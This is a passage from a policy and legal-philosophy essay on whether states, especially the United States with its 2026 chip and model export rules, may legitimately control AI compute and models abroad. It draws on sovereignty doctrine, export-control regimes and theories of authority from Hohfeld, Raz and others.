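He expects customary law to move towards the French and African position, partly because states now have weights they want to protect, though states with strong intelligence services have an obvious reason to resist that change. But none of these governments denies that the United States may regulate an American server. The British position helps a state that wants to restrict exports, since the UK insists that any prohibition on state conduct "must be clearly established" in custom or treaty. This is close to the presumption in the *Lotus* case.

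Refusing a licence also involves no access to anyone's network, so it does not violate sovereignty even on the strictest view. But if American officials used a built-in control to remotely disable processors in a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent, France and the African Union would probably call the access itself a violation, and Japan could call the act a violation because the machines stopped working.

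The dispute affects what a state may do after a theft. A victim of an unlawful act may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise break international law. If the theft was lawful, the victim is limited to *retorsion*, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Refusing to sell chips is normally retorsion, so a government that wants to stop exports to China doesn't have to prove that China did anything illegal.

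### Permanent sovereignty and the comparison with oil

Some defenders of national control want a stronger basis than the fact that international law does not prohibit it. The obvious candidate is *permanent sovereignty over natural resources*, a principle that developing countries established when foreign companies controlled much of their oil and minerals. These companies operated under concession agreements, which gave them exclusive rights over land in return for a royalty paid to the host government.

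In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared in resolution 1803 that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. They must exercise it "in the interest of their national development", as Yew and colleagues quote, and for the well-being of the people. The resolution accepted that a state may nationalise foreign property on grounds such as security or the national interest. It required the state to pay appropriate compensation under both its own rules and international law, and to honour investment agreements it had freely made.

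The Assembly went further in 1974 with the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which extended permanent sovereignty to all of a state's wealth and economic activities and left disputes over compensation mainly to the courts of the nationalising state. The Charter passed by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it.

General Assembly resolutions are not binding in themselves, so their legal force depends on whether they reflect customary law. In 1977 the arbitrator in a dispute between Libya and two American oil companies accepted the 1962 resolution as a statement of customary law, but not the Charter's more radical terms on nationalisation. In 2005 the International Court of Justice confirmed, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, that permanent sovereignty over natural resources is part of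 customary law. Only the narrower version of the principle, which covers natural resources, therefore has solid legal standing, and it is a poor fit for AI.

The land a data centre occupies, the water that cools it and, in many places, the rivers or gas fields behind its electricity are natural resources. A government can refuse to provide them or attach conditions to their use. The building and the machines are ordinary foreign investment, not natural resources, but the state can regulate them under its territorial authority, and the 1974 Charter's phrase "economic activities" would cover them.

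A chip contains minerals that were once a natural resource, and China can rely on permanent sovereignty when it declines to sell rare earths. A lasting claim over products made from those minerals would go much further, giving every mining country a say over most of the world's electronics. China's October 2025 rule about foreign goods containing its rare earths would need another legal basis.

Model weights have no natural location, and people can copy them without using them up. Nothing in the 1962 resolution suggests that its drafters considered anything like them.

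Data may be the better candidate for a natural resource. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has called a country's data a kind of natural resource that companies should not take abroad, "refine" into AI models and sell back. Yew and colleagues take the idea seriously but point out that companies also gather data from people as they use AI, so it matters who benefits from the data as well as where it was produced. If lawyers accepted data as a resource, the principle would mostly strengthen countries whose citizens supply data to American companies, and would do little to justify American export controls.

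The main problem with using the principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources to defend US restrictions on chip exports is that it was meant to help countries with oil in the ground control the foreign companies that pumped it. The nearest modern equivalent is Malaysia regulating an American data centre. American officials already have territorial authority over chips leaving the United States, and gain nothing by describing them as natural resources.

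Yew and colleagues accept that their comparison between AI and oil is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy something the host country had, while AI companies come to sell something it lacks. Oil deposits also can't be moved, whereas companies advertise AI as something any country can "grow". These differences weaken the host's position. A government that took over an oilfield in 1973 had a product the rest of the world needed, but one that takes over a data centre has machines that newer chips will soon outclass, and it depends on the same foreign suppliers for replacements.

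The comparison is most useful as a warning that legal title does not guarantee independence. Many producing countries nationalised their oil but still depended on foreign expertise, because local staff had mostly learned to operate the suppliers' machinery while research and engineering stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in "sovereign AI" projects built around one company's tools. Nvidia's NeMo software, for example, is open source, but using it in a working product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year, or $4.5 million a year for a national cluster of 1,000 chips. They suggest that governments should distinguish training on one vendor's products from skills that would still be useful after a change of supplier. Saudi Aramco, once an American company and now the Saudi national oil company, already scores its suppliers on local training, research and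 salaries.

### What the argument covers

The sovereignty argument is strongest for domestic regulation. China doesn't need other states' permission to require chatbots to promote socialist values, and European Union members don't need it to ban uses of AI that others allow. The main limit is human rights law. The UN experts mentioned it alongside sovereignty in 2015, so a government can't answer a censorship complaint by citing its jurisdiction over a server.

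The case is nearly as strong for stopping exports. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models had doubtful standing in American law, but whether using a model is an "export" makes no difference under international law. Anthropic is an American company, and customary international law gave its foreign customers no right to continued service. If Congress had clearly authorised the order, a foreign government would have had few legal grounds to object, except under its treaties with the United States.

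Treaties seriously qualify the sovereignty argument. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil all belong to the World Trade Organization, so the new licence requirements for chips going there may have to rely on its security exception. A defender of the argument can accept such treaty limits, since states agreed to them voluntarily.

The argument becomes much weaker when a state tries to govern conduct abroad. Its defenders reply that if the United States may refuse to sell chips at all, it may also sell them on conditions, and a buyer in Brazil who dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere. This works fairly well for future sales, but badly for a data centre that bought its chips before the conditions existed and now needs American permission to take on a Chinese customer. Brazil has the same territorial authority over that data centre as the United States has over a factory in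 Texas. Serdy doesn't object in principle to two states having jurisdiction over the same events, but thinks critics rightly fault unilateral sanctions when a state with a weak connection uses them to displace the law of a state with a stronger one. Whether the American connection is strong enough depends on the recognised grounds for regulating conduct abroad, such as nationality and the protective principle, which the presumption of freedom can't provide.

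Sovereignty law gives states almost no help in getting access to AI made elsewhere. It lets them build their own data centres and train their own models, and it protects them from foreign inspectors. But it also leaves exporting states free to stop trading, so importing states have no claim against them if they do. Taiwan could build its TAIDE model because Meta had chosen to release Llama. If Meta had kept the weights private, or the US government had forbidden their release, customary law would have given Taiwan no right to them.

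## Whether state practice and export control regimes can make AI controls legitimate

The presumption of freedom works well for chips at an American port but badly for a data centre in Brazil over which two states claim authority. Defenders of control can try to justify it in cases like the second by pointing to state practice. States have licensed exports of sensitive technology since the 1940s, and dozens coordinate their licensing.

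This record might support the legal claim that a customary rule permitting AI controls forms once enough states impose them and others accept them as lawful. It might also support the moral claim that controls designed in shared institutions have a legitimacy that one government's decision lacks. Either claim could be true without the other, because a custom can develop around a practice that treats poor countries badly, and the main export control regime for civilian technology is a shared institution that creates no legal duties.

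### How practice becomes law

Customary international law requires both general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the practice is a matter of law. In 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice required the practice to be "extensive and virtually uniform" and to include that of specially affected states. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, said in 2018 that *opinio juris* may concern a legal right as well as a duty. For AI controls, states would have to believe that a state supplying chips has a legal right to regulate the foreigners who use them.

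A state that acts from fear, convenience or courtesy doesn't show a belief that it is legally bound to act that way. In the *Lotus* case, France pointed out that states rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions at sea. The Court replied that this would prove a custom only if those states had held back because they felt legally bound to.

One powerful state can start a rule of customary international law. In September 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast. Few governments protested, many made similar claims, and a treaty codified the right in 1958. Most governments gained by accepting Truman's idea because nearly every coastal state could claim a shelf. Only a few states control something that every chip buyer needs, so fewer governments would gain by accepting AI controls. Defenders of those controls therefore have less reason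 to hope for the same sequence.

China's October 2025 rule on foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths is the closest imitation of the American approach. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, denounced it as economic coercion and a grab for power over global supply chains. It would be hard to write a rule of customary law that allowed the American controls on foreign data centres but prohibited the Chinese controls.

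A government that protests against a practice is refusing to accept it as law. Enough protests, especially from the states most affected, stop a rule from forming. If the rule forms anyway, a state that objected persistently from the start is not bound by it. Silence can count as acceptance, but according to the Commission only over time, and only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A few weeks of muted reaction to a chip rule is therefore too short to count as acceptance. In the case Britain lost to Norway in 1951, the Court held a much longer delay against Britain. Norway had been drawing its fishing limits by an unusual method since 1869, and Britain made no formal protest until 1933.

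### Blocking laws and United Nations votes

America's allies have objected to controls of this kind before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by extending export controls to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology. The European Community argued in a legal protest that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no known rule lets a state claim jurisdiction over people abroad because of the goods or technology they possess. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their pipeline contracts. The administration withdrew the measures that November.

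The Europeans later put their objection into a *blocking law*, which forbids a state's own companies to obey particular foreign laws. The European Union adopted it in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and asserted in the preamble that applying those laws abroad violates international law. European companies need permission to comply with the listed American laws, and they can sue to recover losses that the laws cause them. In 2018 the EU added the sanctions on Iran that President Trump had restored to the list.

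The EU blocking statute has protected companies poorly. The French oil company Total abandoned a large Iranian gas project in 2018 because it couldn't risk losing access to American banks. The statute is much stronger as evidence of what the EU accepts as law, since a legislature had to adopt it. However, it covers only the laws it lists, and the 2018 list included no chip controls.

China's own blocking rules, issued in January 2021, apply when a foreign law unjustifiably restricts Chinese companies' normal business with companies in a third country. The November 2026 rule fits that description quite closely, because it limits the computing power that a Malaysian or Brazilian data centre can rent to a Chinese customer. The Chinese government can order people not to comply with such a law, and a Chinese company harmed by someone's compliance can then sue in a Chinese court. A Malaysian operator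 with no assets in China would have little to fear from such a lawsuit.

The UN General Assembly has voted against the American embargo on Cuba every year for decades. In October 2024, 187 states supported the resolution and only the United States and Israel opposed it. A year later, after American lobbying, the vote was 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions. EU members have usually voted with the majority, saying they object to the embargo's effects outside the United States.

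The same EU members join the United States in voting against a broader resolution that opposes "unilateral coercive measures" in general. It passes with well over 100 votes, mostly from developing countries. The resolution condemns measures "not in accordance with international law" but does not specify which measures those are.

EU governments impose sanctions themselves and think that a state may refuse to trade, but they object when a state tells other countries' companies whom to trade with. This distinction explains their seemingly inconsistent votes. Too many states use and defend unilateral export controls for the record to show a general prohibition on them, but it also shows no general acceptance of controls that apply abroad.

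In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment at American urging, but each did so under its own law. When the United States extended its controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries. Dutch officials exercise ordinary territorial authority when they decide what leaves the Netherlands. Their decision is good evidence that states may license exports, but it does little to show that an American agency may regulate a Dutch company.

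### How governments reacted in 2026

The June order on Anthropic's models gave governments little time to take a legal position. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, an essay published that month, says the order reportedly cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, and that the effect on allies was clear at June's G7 meeting. But a government can resent losing a service without thinking that the supplier's government broke the law.

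The November rule drew more formal responses. The Commerce Department made it public on 16 November, three days before its official date, and China objected the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and of "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual phrase for American law applied abroad. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson threatened countermeasures to protect the country's sovereignty and security, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither spokesperson named a legal rule that the United States had broken, but a complaint about jurisdiction is a legal complaint, and China is a specially affected state because it is the rule's main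 target.

The five countries that now need licences for advanced chips reacted much more mildly. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with it to "circumvent or violate the laws of other countries". Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country didn't want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its likely effects. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud company, at the FBI's request. Megaspeed was suspected of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, but denies wrongdoing.

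Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

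Brazil's government began by assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). It was more combative about American tariffs, which it asked the World Trade Organization to investigate in the same week, according to Galão (2026) in *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump*. The United States blocked the request on 24 November, but under the organisation's rules it can't block a second one.

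The European Union was not on the November list. In January 2025, two of its commissioners had responded to the AI Diffusion Rule by saying they were concerned that it gave some member states worse access to chips than others. They appealed to American interests, arguing that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk, and did not repeat the legal argument of 1982.

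### Compliance under pressure

A defender of the November rule could read these responses as acceptance. Five governments faced an American rule about data centres on their territory, and none of these responses amounted to a legal protest.

The statements don't go that far. Singapore's refers to "the laws of other countries" without conceding that those laws bind anyone in Singapore. In March 2025 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had told parliament that Singapore was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it would enforce those agreed multilaterally. Governments rarely state *opinio juris* more clearly, and his statement counts against the claim that unilateral controls have become customary law. Singapore discourages evasion to protect its reputation as a business hub.

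On 1 December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in the country by American companies be exported only to the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he rejected any similar restriction on companies from China or elsewhere. He said he didn't expect a problem "because we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to develop its semiconductor industry.

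The condition Anwar described isn't in the November rule, which concerns chips going to Malaysia. His reasoning is still revealing because he treated the American demand as a condition of investment. He compared it to a Saudi investor in Malaysia's oil sector requiring the oil to go to Saudi Arabia for processing. Accepting an investor's conditions doesn't in itself mean recognising the investor's right to govern.

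Economic pressure affects treaties and customary law differently. If Malaysia signed a treaty accepting American oversight of its data centres because it feared losing access to chips, the treaty would generally still bind it. International law voids treaties obtained by the threat or use of force, but not usually those obtained by economic pressure. Custom depends on what states believe the law to be, so compliance out of fear is weaker evidence of a customary rule. Compliance by data centre operators is weaker evidence still, because they are private companies and many would obey a foreign rule they thought unlawful rather than lose their next shipment.

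The American government hasn't offered a consistent legal view either. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* contrasts three positions the administration took in 2026. In February Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told governments at a summit in India that American suppliers could give them sovereign AI "within your borders, under your control". On 23 June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called digital sovereignty a trap and urged countries to innovate together in trusted coalitions such as Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Between those two speeches, the Commerce Department cut off all foreign users' access to two models without publishing any theory of sovereignty.

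Kratsios was promoting exports and Helberg was arguing about industrial strategy, so neither speech is a formal legal position. But a government that wants to establish a customary right has to claim one. If the US government believes it may regulate a Malaysian data centre because the chips inside are American, none of these accounts explains why, and Kratsios's speech suggests the opposite. The legal argument from state practice therefore fails, for now, to justify governing conduct abroad. That is where defenders need it most, since states can stop exports at their own borders without it.

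### What the existing regimes bind states to

The moral claim rests on shared institutions. Four of them are the usual models for AI controls, and they differ greatly in membership and legal force. Several cover *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

| Regime | Who takes part | What it binds them to | What excluded states or critics object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | 42 states, including the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China, Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand | No legal duties. Members agree lists of weapons and dual-use goods, license exports under their own laws and share information about sales and refusals | Suppliers decide what is sensitive, and buyers live with the result |
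| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | 48 governments, including China and Brazil | No legal duties. Members supply listed nuclear items on agreed conditions, usually including international inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities | It acts as a cartel and bends its rules for friends, as Pakistan complained after India received an exemption in 2008 |
| Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) | Every UN member | Binding. States must keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors and must operate effective export controls | Fifteen governments made law for all the others |
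| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Almost every state, but not India, Pakistan or Israel | Binding. Most members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, while five keep theirs and promise to pursue disarmament | It permanently divides states into those that may have the bomb and those that may not |

None of these regimes authorises the American AI controls. Wassenaar comes closest, since its lists include computers and electronics. But the American controls since 2022 go well beyond those lists, and under Wassenaar's founding document the arrangement will not be directed "against any state or group of states", whereas the November rule singles out customers from particular countries. Wassenaar also works by consensus, and Russia is a member, so since the invasion of Ukraine the United States and its allies have, understandably, increasingly agreed new controls outside it. Fewer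 states have therefore consented to these controls.

If a model could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, Resolution 1540 could support a licence requirement aimed at such groups, since this would fit its purpose. The resolution would not justify licensing the computing power that a Chinese company rents to train a translation model.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain. Under Article IV, members that give up nuclear weapons keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. Developing countries have long complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group takes back part of what Article IV promised by adding conditions that buyers never negotiated, but they can at least cite the treaty when they object. Brazil and Malaysia have no comparable promise about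 chips. They may get licences, but they have no agreed standard to cite if the United States refuses.

Some critics reject the whole tradition of export controls. *Export Control as National Security Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) prints two replies to an essay on the history of American controls. In one, a research scholar at Yale Law School describes export controls as tools "in service of US hegemony" and argues that they restrict a technology's users when they should restrict its harmful uses. This criticism has some force against the November rule, which gives more weight to who owns the customer than to what the customer is doing, though its exemption for recommender systems does consider use. In the other reply, a Harvard research fellow recalls that a group of naval powers agreed in 1909 on a list of goods with both civilian and military value, and that the idea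 collapsed within five years, in the First World War. Wassenaar now has roughly the same problem, because shared lists are fragile when the states that wrote them become enemies.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standards

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposed standards for judging such institutions. In their account, a legitimate institution is morally justified in making rules and trying to get others to follow them, and the people it addresses have moral reasons to comply even with rules they dislike.

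Their standards ask for the following:

- **Consent.** Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. This is necessary but not enough.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not commit serious injustices, such as violating basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct must broadly match its stated goals and procedures.
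- **Openness to criticism.** It must give outsiders reliable information, hold its officials to account and allow people to challenge the terms of that accountability.

Buchanan and Keohane designed their standards of legitimacy for international institutions, not for one government's rules. The standards are still useful for judging the American controls, because the controls have effects like those of an international regime. The controls do poorly on the consent standard, since the countries under the November rule had no part in writing it. The United States has a better case on comparative benefit, because no international body currently stops armed forces hostile to it from renting advanced chips, and the Wassenaar Arrangement can't act without Russia's agreement.

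The integrity of the US controls is doubtful. If the danger is that Chinese companies rent computing power in Malaysia, it is hard to explain why American-owned data centres there are exempt. The best justification is that the US government can supervise American companies more easily. This may be true, but the exemption also favours American business.

The late comment period counts against Washington on openness. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) also points out that the rule gives no reason for listing Brazil in particular. The newsletter guesses that the reason involves a project under construction in the port of Pecém. A Brazilian official who wants the country removed from the list shouldn't have to guess why it was included. Existing regimes are more open but not exemplary. Wassenaar publishes its control lists but keeps its members'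 deliberations confidential.

A sceptic will say that appealing to state practice mistakes power for morality. Rich suppliers wrote the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, the five permanent members dominate the Security Council, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. On this view, decades of practice show only what powerful states can do, and organising that practice into a regime just makes it look more official.

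The best defences of existing control regimes appeal to consent and reciprocity. A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement requires licences from its own exporters as well as urging other states to do the same. A country that gives up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty gets similar restraint from its neighbours, which many governments wanted more than a bomb. Members of such arrangements have a moral reason to keep their word, because others have limited themselves in reliance on it. Most states also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without facing a cut-off from something they already depended on.

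The reply works only where the consent is real. Buchanan and Keohane themselves warn that a weak state's consent may not be substantially voluntary when stronger states can make the consequences of refusal too severe. The Netherlands had some room to bargain in 2023 because it is home to ASML, but Malaysia, by Anwar's account, had no other choice. The November rule also lacks reciprocity. Washington would not let Malaysian inspectors decide which customers a data centre in Virginia may serve, and it condemned China for claiming a similar power through rare earths. So the moral argument from shared institutions has force, but it gives little support to the American measures of 2026.

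### Proposals for shared control of compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) surveys several researchers' proposals for institutions that could supply the missing consent. Haydn Belfield, for instance, sees the American chip controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime. He would add an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also proposes domestic regulation tied to computing power and an American-led partnership of allies to build advanced AI.

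*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training models above an agreed amount of computing power. Chips would carry built-in limits, a global registry would track them, and states would license exports and cap production. The proposal draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and on the Wassenaar Arrangement. The paper does not assume that the political will to adopt it exists.

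A compute treaty would be comparable to the Non-Proliferation Treaty only if it had its own version of Article IV. Suppose Malaysia let international inspectors monitor its large data centres, and exporting states promised in return to sell it chips unless the inspectors found a violation. Malaysia would then have a reason to accept the controls and a neutral body to appeal to. The United States could no longer add Malaysia to a list on its own assessment, which is the most likely reason it would refuse. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* suggests something weaker, an American assurance that access will outlast elections and changes of policy. That assurance would still let the United States stop supplying a country that became an adversary.

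Inspectors would also need technical tools, but Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records already show who used how many chips and for how long, but each company has records only for its own customers. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training.

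The obvious solution is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip to count its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry it. The total is five and a half to eight years, and by then chipmaking may be spread across too many companies for a handful of governments to require the meter. Ansari thinks inspectors could accept imperfect security, as nuclear inspectors do, if tampering leaves traces they can find.

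## The case that legal permission is not moral justification

Suppose the legal arguments all succeed, so that no treaty or custom stops the United States from cutting foreigners off from an American model. A critic can accept this and still deny that it justifies the cut-off. The reasoning goes like this:

1. International law gives states certain powers, including the power to decide what leaves their territory.
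2. History and force, as well as good reasons, settled which states hold these powers and how far the powers reach.
3. A state that holds a power for such a mixture of causes isn't right to hold it just because it does.
4. So a government that cites its legal power has not yet shown that it ought to have the power, or that it is using the power rightly.

Premise 2 is easy to support. Nvidia and Anthropic are both based in California, which the United States took from Mexico in a war that ended in 1848. American officials' authority over the two companies goes back to that conquest. The general rules of international law have a similar history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* describes the United Nations Charter as based partly on rules and partly on a concert of great powers, five of which kept a veto in the Security Council. Customary law also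 binds newly independent states, which had no chance to consent to it. Radnoti (2023) goes further, arguing that a legitimate authority needs some boundary around the people it governs, but that the boundaries only happen to be territorial and to enclose today's states.

Premise 3 means that the moral justification for a power has to come from something other than legal permission, such as a theory of territorial rights. It doesn't mean that every power with a violent origin is illegitimate, and hardly anyone thinks Mexico should now license Nvidia's exports. One possible moral reason for American officials to control chip exports is that they are best placed to spot a weapons programme. That may be a good reason, and it would be just as good if no legal rule mentioned exports.

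The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have resisted the split between law and morality. He thought that genuine law is morally binding, because lawyers find out what the law is by looking for the principles that best fit and justify treaties, state practice and other legal materials. On his view, a defender of AI controls who cites the *Lotus* case must still defend the permission morally, and must do so as part of the legal argument rather than after it.

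The conclusion separates holding a power from using it, and the June 2026 dispute shows why that distinction matters. Anthropic accepted the government's power to block unsafe models but objected to how the government had used it. It asked for a process "grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). An appeal to sovereignty can't settle a disagreement like that. *The Enduring Significance of State Sovereignty*, a commentary on the world after the September 2001 attacks, observes that merely invoking sovereignty has "little determinate consequence for legal and political judgments".

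### What a liberty to withhold leaves open

In 1913 the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. He distinguished four and defined each by what it means for somebody else.

| What a state may have | What it means for the other party | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A *claim* | The other party has a duty | If a treaty promised Malaysia chips, Malaysia would have a claim to them |
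| A *liberty* | The other party has no claim that the state act differently | If no treaty promises chips, the United States may refuse to sell them |
| A *power* | The state can change the other party's duties or rights | The June letter gave Anthropic a new duty to obtain a licence |
| An *immunity* | The other party cannot change the state's legal position | The US Congress cannot repeal a Brazilian law |

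Under customary law, withholding a model is a liberty. If the United States has this liberty against Canada, that means only that Canada has no legal claim to the model. It doesn't oblige Canada to accept the result. Similarly, two people who see the same banknote on the pavement are each free to pick it up, and neither has to stand aside for the other. Canada could train its own model, buy from a Chinese developer or stop selling uranium to American power stations, unless some treaty prevented it. Canadian officials probably aren't allowed to break into Anthropic's servers to turn the model back on, but that is because other rules protect the servers.

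A legal liberty does not imply a moral one. The law lets people break a promise to visit a sick friend, even when doing so is wrong. A "moral right to withhold" could mean that the United States has no moral duty to supply the model, or that other states would be wrong to interfere if it refused, and the legal liberty to withhold proves neither claim.

Hohfeld's distinctions also explain why the freedom to sell chips on conditions doesn't let the United States impose new conditions on chips that a Brazilian operator already owns. A buyer who accepts conditions takes on a duty by promising to meet them. To impose a new duty on an operator that promised nothing, the United States needs a power over that operator, which the liberty to refuse sales doesn't give it.

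American officials could reply that they are only announcing when they will refuse future sales. They would be at liberty to do that, but then an operator that ignored the rule would do nothing wrong and would only risk losing its next shipment. Officials speak of licences and "evasion", which suggests they think such an operator has broken a duty, so they still have to explain where their power to impose that duty comes from.

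### Raz's test and the people affected abroad

In *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, Scherz treats legitimate authority as a moral version of Hohfeld's power. Whoever has it can give people duties by issuing directives. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when someone has this power. He called it the *service conception* because an authority must serve the people under it.

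Under Raz's central test, the *normal justification thesis*, people are under a legitimate authority if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. For example, a cook already has good reason not to poison customers. If a food inspector tells the cook to keep meat below five degrees, and the cook will poison fewer people by following that instruction than by sniffing the meat, the inspector has authority on this matter. The cook should follow the rule even when a particular steak smells fine, because the rule is only useful if it replaces the cook's own judgment.

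*The Service Conception* also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it oneself (the *independence condition*). An official might choose better spouses for people than they would choose themselves, but this would not give the official authority over their marriages.

Anthropic already had reason not to help people break into computers, and the government may have known more about likely attackers. The June order could therefore have passed Raz's central test, depending on how dangerous the jailbreak was. But Raz also held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise their trust in it is a matter of luck. The letter did not explain the security concern, so the order would fall short on this point even if the government's assessment was correct.

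Raz's account is harder to apply to the lawyer in Toronto who lost access to Fable 5. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, describes command as the paradigmatic exercise of authority, and a command calls for obedience. Nobody commanded the lawyer. The Commerce Department had power over Canadian users' work but didn't claim their obedience, so Raz's account doesn't show that it had authority over them, but also gives no grounds for condemning the order for lacking it.

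The account can still cover such people indirectly, through the reasons that apply to those who give and receive the orders. Scherz quotes Raz's remark that public authority rests ultimately on "the moral duty which individuals owe their fellow humans", and argues that the reasons binding a state concern people outside its borders as well as its citizens. On this reading, an order that served Americans by ignoring everyone else would be defective even if every American had reason to obey it. The June letter doesn't show whether officials considered the effect on foreign users.

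The November rule is different because it does direct foreigners. For example, a Brazilian data centre above the threshold must obtain a licence. Whether the operator would act better on its own reasons by obeying Washington depends on which reasons are at stake. BIS announced the rule as a way to keep others from using sensitive technology to threaten "U.S. national security". The operator has strong reason not to help anyone design weapons for use against civilians, and American intelligence agencies may know far more than it does about a customer's military links. But it has no obvious reason to protect America's commercial lead over China, and Washington can't create one by issuing a rule.

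On Raz's account, an institution can have authority on some matters and not others. American authority over the operator might cover customers with ties to an army, but would be hard to extend to other customers.

Critics object that Raz's test justifies too much. Scott Hershovitz argues that it can't deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this as a stronger objection than the complaint that Raz set no substantive limits. The same problem arises internationally, because the state with the best intelligence service could acquire authority over data centres everywhere. Other critics hold that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz considers in *The Problem of Authority* whether consent or membership of a community might create one. A Brazilian operator is not a member of the American political community and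 may never have consented to its rules.

The independence condition gives Raz a partial defence, because it may matter more that Brazilians decide for themselves whom their companies serve than that they always decide well. But in Scherz's account, states are entitled to say "you can't tell me what to do" only about matters that affect no one else, and few matters are like that. This limits the defence for both Brazil and the United States. Neither can treat its decision as purely its own business when a Brazilian data centre serves a hostile army or a US export ban shuts down software in a foreign hospital, because both affect other countries.

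Scherz's argument is about when states should obey international institutions, and it supports control by a shared institution much better than control by the US government. It also rests on reasonable disagreement about what the right reasons are, so American officials could be correct about the danger from China and still lack the standing to impose their view on people who reasonably disagree.

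### Roberts on legitimate control

Huw Roberts (2024), in *Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, makes legitimacy part of the definition of sovereignty. His opening example is Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Health authorities needed phones to detect each other by Bluetooth, and Apple and Google controlled the software that allowed it. In May 2020 the companies released a tool that solved the problem but prevented governments from building central databases of infections. Britain and Germany accepted those terms, while France rejected them and kept its own app. If sovereignty just means control, an observer can record who set the terms but cannot judge whether Apple and Google should have set them.

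Roberts therefore defines digital sovereignty as *legitimate* control. He adapts three features that theorists traditionally attribute to sovereignty: authority, territory and supremacy. He replaces land with a stack of technological layers, from minerals and chips through networks and cloud computing to AI models, apps and devices. States are first among equals in his account, rather than single supreme rulers, and share authority over these layers with companies and others.

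The most important feature is authority, which Roberts says requires the consent of the people a technology affects. Consent can take two forms. *Input legitimacy* comes from how people make decisions, such as through democratic votes, transparency and accountability. *Output legitimacy* comes from results, such as meeting public needs or protecting rights. Roberts doesn't offer a formula for combining them, but he wants a framework for comparing the claims of, for example, a democracy that points to its elections and an authoritarian government that points to its performance.

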